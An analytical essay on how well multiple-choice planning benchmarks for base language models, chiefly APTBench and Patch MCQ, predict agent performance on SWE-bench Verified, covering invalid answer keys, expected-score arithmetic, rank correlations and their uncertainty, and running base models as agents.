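The audit is hard to square with some of APTBench's published scores. Suppose each of the 133 invalid repair questions has two equally good options, only one of which earns credit. A perfect solver would get all 14 valid questions right and half of the others, for an expected score of

(14 + 133/2) / 147 = 54.8%

Neither paper includes this calculation, but in the APTBench paper, Kimi K2's base model scored 85.7% on these questions (126 of 147). Even if it got all 14 valid questions right, it must have picked the key in at least 112 of the 133 invalid ones. The chance of doing that by picking at random between two good options is less than one in a trillion. Eight other base models scored above 54.8%, including the small Qwen3-4B at 61.9%.

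So in most of the invalid questions, something must have made the key more attractive than the other options, and it could be a cue. The distractors are edited copies of the key, so the key tends to be the option most similar to the others, even when one of the edits is harmless. Each prompt also includes three solved examples, and a model might learn from them what an unaltered plan looks like. But the smallest models scored only 17% to 25%, so if cues explain the high scores, using them takes some ability.

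Models could also answer from memory. The GitHub threads are public, and a model trained on one might recognise the accepted reply even after a language model had summarised it.

Another possibility is that the audit was too strict for what the questions were meant to test. In the earlier example of downgrading a package, the repair works with or without the uninstall step, so a question that offers both plans fails the audit. But many people would choose the full plan because it is more careful. Qin and colleagues wanted questions with a best answer, and the key could be the best answer here if the question asked for the most thorough repair. The prompt asks only for the "correct" plan, so the criticism is fair, but a model could guess which plan the question's makers intended.

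The keyed answer can also be wrong and still be the least bad option. If a plan to reinstall a package doesn't answer the question about the dataset, the same plan with its steps in the wrong order doesn't either. A competent model would choose the version with the steps in the right order and be marked correct, even though the plan is irrelevant.

A perfect solver gets an invalid question right whenever the key is still clearly the best option, whether or not the key is correct, and gets half of the rest right. It can match Kimi K2's 112 correct answers only if the key is clearly best in at least 91 of the 133 invalid questions (68%). That seems plausible, since perturbing a plan usually makes it somewhat worse even when it doesn't make it fail.

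The most likely explanation is therefore that most of these keys are the best option but either not the only acceptable one or not right at all, and that cues add to their appeal. Hiding the problem description wouldn't separate these causes, because someone who knows how packages work could reject a garbled reinstallation without knowing what had gone wrong. Having people mark every acceptable option and then rank all the options would be more informative, and with 147 questions it would be a small job.

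### How well do the scores predict agent performance?

Yu and colleagues ran APTBench on ten base models and compared the results with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the post-trained versions, which ranged from 38.8% to 80.6%. They used two measures of agreement. Pearson's *r* measures how close the points on a graph of the two scores come to a straight line. Spearman's *ρ* compares only the rankings. For ten models without ties, it is

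*ρ* = 1 − Σ*d*² / 165

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for no relationship.

| Questions | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| APTBench, software average | 0.942 | 0.879 |
| APTBench, deep-research average | 0.962 | 0.903 |
| Setup plans | 0.910 | 0.818 |
| Repair plans | 0.871 | 0.770 |
| Report structures | 0.823 | 0.491 |
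| Next step in a web search (English) | 0.923 | 0.842 |
| Next step in fixing a bug | 0.873 | 0.806 |
| Writing a test | 0.434 | 0.316 |
| Patch MCQ, DeepSWE tasks | 0.915 | 0.867 |
| Patch MCQ, SWE-bench Verified tasks | 0.971 | 0.903 |

Scores on the parts with perturbed plans predict agent performance fairly well, apart from the ranking on report structures. The share of invalid questions in a part is a poor guide to how well its scores predict performance. The repair-plan questions had more than twice the invalid rate of the test-writing questions but predicted agent performance much better. The test-writing questions predict poorly because all 14 base models in the APTBench paper scored between 21% and 29% on them, which is too narrow a range to separate the models.

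Patch MCQ has much stricter questions, because its makers ran every option against the project's tests, but it ranked the models no better than APTBench did. The difference between 0.879 and 0.867 is the smallest possible with ten models and no ties, the same as swapping two neighbours in a ranking. Patch MCQ's scores are easier to interpret, though. A score of 50% means that the model chose the action that passed the tests half the time, whereas 50% on APTBench reflects both good choices and lucky picks among equally good options.

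Some other tests predict agent performance less well. On the same ten models, Yu and colleagues found a Spearman correlation with agent performance of 0.091 for MBPP and −0.394 for HumanEval, two tests of writing short programs. RepoBench, in which a model completes code using other files from the same project, had the highest correlation of the ordinary coding tests. Its correlation of 0.830 was close to APTBench's.

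### How a flawed test can rank models

Suppose a model recognises the acceptable options with probability *a* and otherwise guesses among all four. On a valid question, its expected score is *a* + (1 − *a*)/4. If a second option is just as good as the key, the model picks the wrong one of the two half the time, so its expected score is *a*/2 + (1 − *a*)/4. When a share *w* of the questions have this fault, the expected score on the whole test is

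1/4 + *a*(3/4 − *w*/2)

The score still rises with *a*, so better models tend to score higher. With no invalid questions, two models with *a* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.8 would score 55% and 85%. With 43.2% invalid, they would score 46% and 68%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 21, which makes similar models harder to separate.

Wrong keys do more damage if one of the distractors is right. A model that recognises the right answer then loses the mark, and the expected score is

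1/4 + *a*(3/4 − *w*)

If more than 75% of the questions had this fault, better models would get lower scores. The audit found 90.5% of the repair questions invalid, so if all of those had this fault, a perfect solver would score 9.5%. But repair scores rise with agent performance, so this can't be the usual fault.

Both formulas assume that the faults affect all models in the same way, which may not be true. A stronger model may be more likely to identify an unusual plan that works, and a model trained on text from the language model that wrote the distractors may be biased toward their style.

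A flawed test can also rank models well because it measures something more general than its makers intended. APTBench's deep-research questions are about searching the web and writing reports, but the average score on them predicted success at fixing software slightly better than the average score on the software questions did. The best single predictor, with a Spearman correlation of 0.988, was a deep-research score based on how many words a model's short Chinese answers shared with the reference answers. With 21 scores and only ten models, one score could easily do that well partly by luck. But the overall pattern suggests that good base models are good at many things, and that much of APTBench's predictive power comes from this.

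Model size alone doesn't determine the general ability. In the APTBench paper's results, Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, has a higher software average than Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion.

| Base model | Setup plans | Repair plans | Next step in fixing a bug | Writing a test | Software average | Deep-research average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5 | 17.0 | 27.2 | 25.2 | 24.3 | 28.5 |
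| Qwen3-4B | 71.9 | 61.9 | 42.0 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.0 | 32.0 | 50.6 | 25.4 | 34.9 | 43.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 78.5 | 74.2 | 33.7 | 29.1 | 40.3 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89.2 | 83.7 | 60.9 | 29.2 | 49.9 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.2 | 82.3 | 58.0 | 24.9 | 50.0 | 66.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 84.0 | 85.7 | 52.3 | 28.0 | 52.6 | 53.1 |

Qin and colleagues think the difference comes from training data suited to agents. They also found that long inputs distort the results. GLM-4.5 did well on setup plans but scored zero at writing the next command in a bug fix, a task whose inputs run to 32,000 tokens or more. When they left out the tasks with the longest inputs, APTBench correlated more strongly with SWE-bench Verified.

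### What ten models can't show

Yu and colleagues' correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only ten models, and they are reported without intervals. Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation, gives a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.97 for APTBench's Spearman correlation of 0.879, and about 0.51 to 0.97 for Patch MCQ's 0.867. These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the models as independent, when three of the ten are from NVIDIA's Nemotron family and two are from DeepSeek.

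The wide range of ability among the models also makes prediction look easier than it is. On the DeepSWE questions, Patch MCQ ranks the three weakest models in the right order. All its mistakes are among the other seven, where the Spearman correlation is only 0.61. A developer choosing between two strong models would get much less help than the overall correlation suggests.

Small changes in method also affect the correlation. When Yu and colleagues built Patch MCQ from a third set of coding tasks, SWE-Pro, the correlation for all ten models fell to 0.61. When they used the DeepSWE questions but scored each option separately instead of showing all four together, it fell from 0.867 to 0.665. Either change affects the correlation far more than the choice between APTBench and Patch MCQ does.

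The final scores also depend on how each company post-trained its model. Yu and colleagues controlled for this by fine-tuning three base models in the same way. The fine-tuned models solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Patch MCQ scores predicted this order when the questions came from SWE-Pro or SWE-bench Verified, but reversed one pair when they came from DeepSWE. These results are weak evidence either way, because a random ranking of three models is right one time in six.

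Developers mostly want to compare versions of one model during training rather than rank finished models from different companies. Two versions saved a few days apart may differ by only a point or two, but on 147 questions, a score near 85% has a standard error of about three points from the choice of questions alone. The APTBench paper doesn't include a series of versions from a single training run, so it doesn't show whether the test can detect such small improvements.

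A correlation can also disappear once people optimise for the score. The Tencent lab that produced APTBench also developed Youtu-LLM and used the benchmark on its base model. That is reasonable if the training data was unrelated to the test. But Qin and colleagues also suggest using their method to produce training data on a large scale. A model trained on many altered plans could learn to spot the unaltered one, which would raise its score without improving its planning.

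### Choosing a plan and producing one

Models that are better at choosing the right plan are often better at producing one, so testing the first ability can be a good substitute for testing the second. In STEPBENCH, Rahmani and colleagues compared scores on their short tasks with the share of complete plans that a judge model accepted, using 14 configurations of 12 models.

| Task | Spearman correlation with valid complete plans |
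|---|---|
| Put shuffled steps in order | 0.96 |
| Choose the last step | 0.95 |
| Find the incorrect step | 0.93 |
| Write the next step | 0.89 |
| Choose a missing step | 0.85 |

Nobody carried out these plans, so the scores correlate with a fallible judge's opinion of the plans, not with their success. Rahmani and colleagues point out that the correlation holds across models but not across procedures. A model that puts a recipe's steps in the right order may still write a bad plan for that recipe.

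Individual models can be far from the trend. Qwen3-4B and a later version trained to follow instructions scored similarly on ordering steps (38.0% and 35.2%), but the judge accepted 11.2% of the first model's complete plans and 57.3% of the second's. Qwen3-14B scored 24.9% on choosing a missing step, no better than random guessing, yet the judge accepted 66.2% of its complete plans.

Producing a plan isn't always harder than completing a short task. GPT-5.6-sol restored the reference order for 63.0% of procedures, but 92.1% of the plans it wrote were valid. The scoring explains at least part of the gap, because the judge accepts other orders that work, while only the reference order counts as correct in the ordering task.

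For comparison, *ACPBench Hard* (2025) turns the seven tasks of ACPBench into open questions whose answers a program checks exactly, and adds an eighth task, choosing an action that brings the goal closer. For example, a model has to list every possible action instead of picking the one possible action out of four, and the program compares its list with the full set. GPT-4o got 25% of the 1,040 questions right, and o1-preview got 44%.

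GPT-4o made more errors on the open questions than on the multiple-choice ones in every task the two tests share, except validation. The open questions are harder partly because of strict scoring, in which one missing action makes the whole list wrong. With partial credit for incomplete lists, o1-preview's score would rise from 44% to 57%. In validation, GPT-4o scored 62% when finding the first impossible action in a plan and 53.9% when choosing among four descriptions of a plan. Options therefore don't always make a task easier, although the two validation questions aren't quite the same.

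The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, but its method of checking answers is still useful. Some questions have too many right answers to list, so the program uses a planner to test the model's answer. For example, if the answer is a fact that supposedly can never become true, the planner searches for a sequence of actions that makes it true. If it finds one, the answer is wrong.

Yu and colleagues compared two measures of base models, both taken at the same point in a bug fix. In Patch MCQ, the model chooses an action. In the second measure, it takes over from the recorded agent and has three steps to finish the fix. It succeeds if any of a fixed number of attempts passes the tests. With 32 attempts on DeepSWE tasks, the second measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.951 with the final SWE-bench Verified scores, compared with 0.867 for Patch MCQ.

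A model can rank differently on the two measures. Kimi K2 had the best Patch MCQ score on SWE-bench Verified tasks, 59.7%, when the models answered without reasoning first, but it came fifth when they had to write the fix.

Yu and colleagues' third measure is the probability the base model assigns to the recorded successful action, adjusted for the action's length. It uses no options or attempts, and on DeepSWE it had a correlation of 0.964. A developer who only wants to rank base models may therefore not need distractors, though they are still useful for finding out which mistakes a model fails to recognise.

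There is some direct evidence that better plans lead to better results. Sun and colleagues had three models refine their written plans before carrying them out on 400 tool-use tasks, and both the plans and the results improved for all three. This supports testing plans, but the models wrote their own, so the study doesn't show that choosing well among someone else's plans would have the same benefit.

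### Running the base model instead

In October 2026, the APTBench team proposed running the base model as an agent instead. Qin and colleagues got six base models to solve some of SWE-bench Verified this way, and the solve rates differed enough to tell the models apart.

APTBench can also track one model through training, though this is the use with the least evidence. Qin and colleagues tested nine versions of their 30-billion-parameter model. Its success rate rose from 10.2% to 27.3% during the stage when they first added agent trajectories to the training data and lengthened the model's inputs. In the last third of that stage, the rate rose by 4.4 points, while the average of their usual tests rose by only 0.09.

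The logs make such changes easier to explain. Just before that stage, 97% of the model's tool calls were already valid, but only 36% of its attempts produced a usable patch. Afterwards, 64% did. If a multiple-choice score had risen by the same amount, we couldn't have told from the score whether the model had become better at using tools, editing code or testing its work.

Full runs are also subject to error, partly because model rankings can change with the scaffold. When Qin and colleagues ran six models on the same tasks with two scaffolds, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.89. APTBench's software average agrees with final agent performance about as closely as those two rankings agree with each other, although the comparison involves different models.

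The three borrowed steps at the start of each log also raised the solve rate. On a 100-task sample, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 33% of tasks with them and 24% without, and MiMo-V2.5 solved 42% with them and 28% without. Qin and colleagues stopped at three steps because some longer openings gave away part of the solution.

Running an agent also takes much more computation than having a model choose a letter. Eight runs of 500 tasks make 4,000 trajectories per model, each up to 30 steps long. A developer could run fewer, but every run still needs a working test environment. Mistakes in the project's tests affect the score, just as they affect the answer key in Patch MCQ.

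Qin and colleagues gave four of the models the same light fine-tuning and found that their ranking stayed the same. A random ranking of four models would match only one time in 24, so this is somewhat stronger evidence than Yu and colleagues' test with three. But the size of the differences is harder to predict. As base models, MiMo-V2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 37.7% and 34.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Their developers' own post-trained versions solved 74.0% and 49.4% with the ordinary scaffold, so the gap grew from 3.5 points to almost 25.
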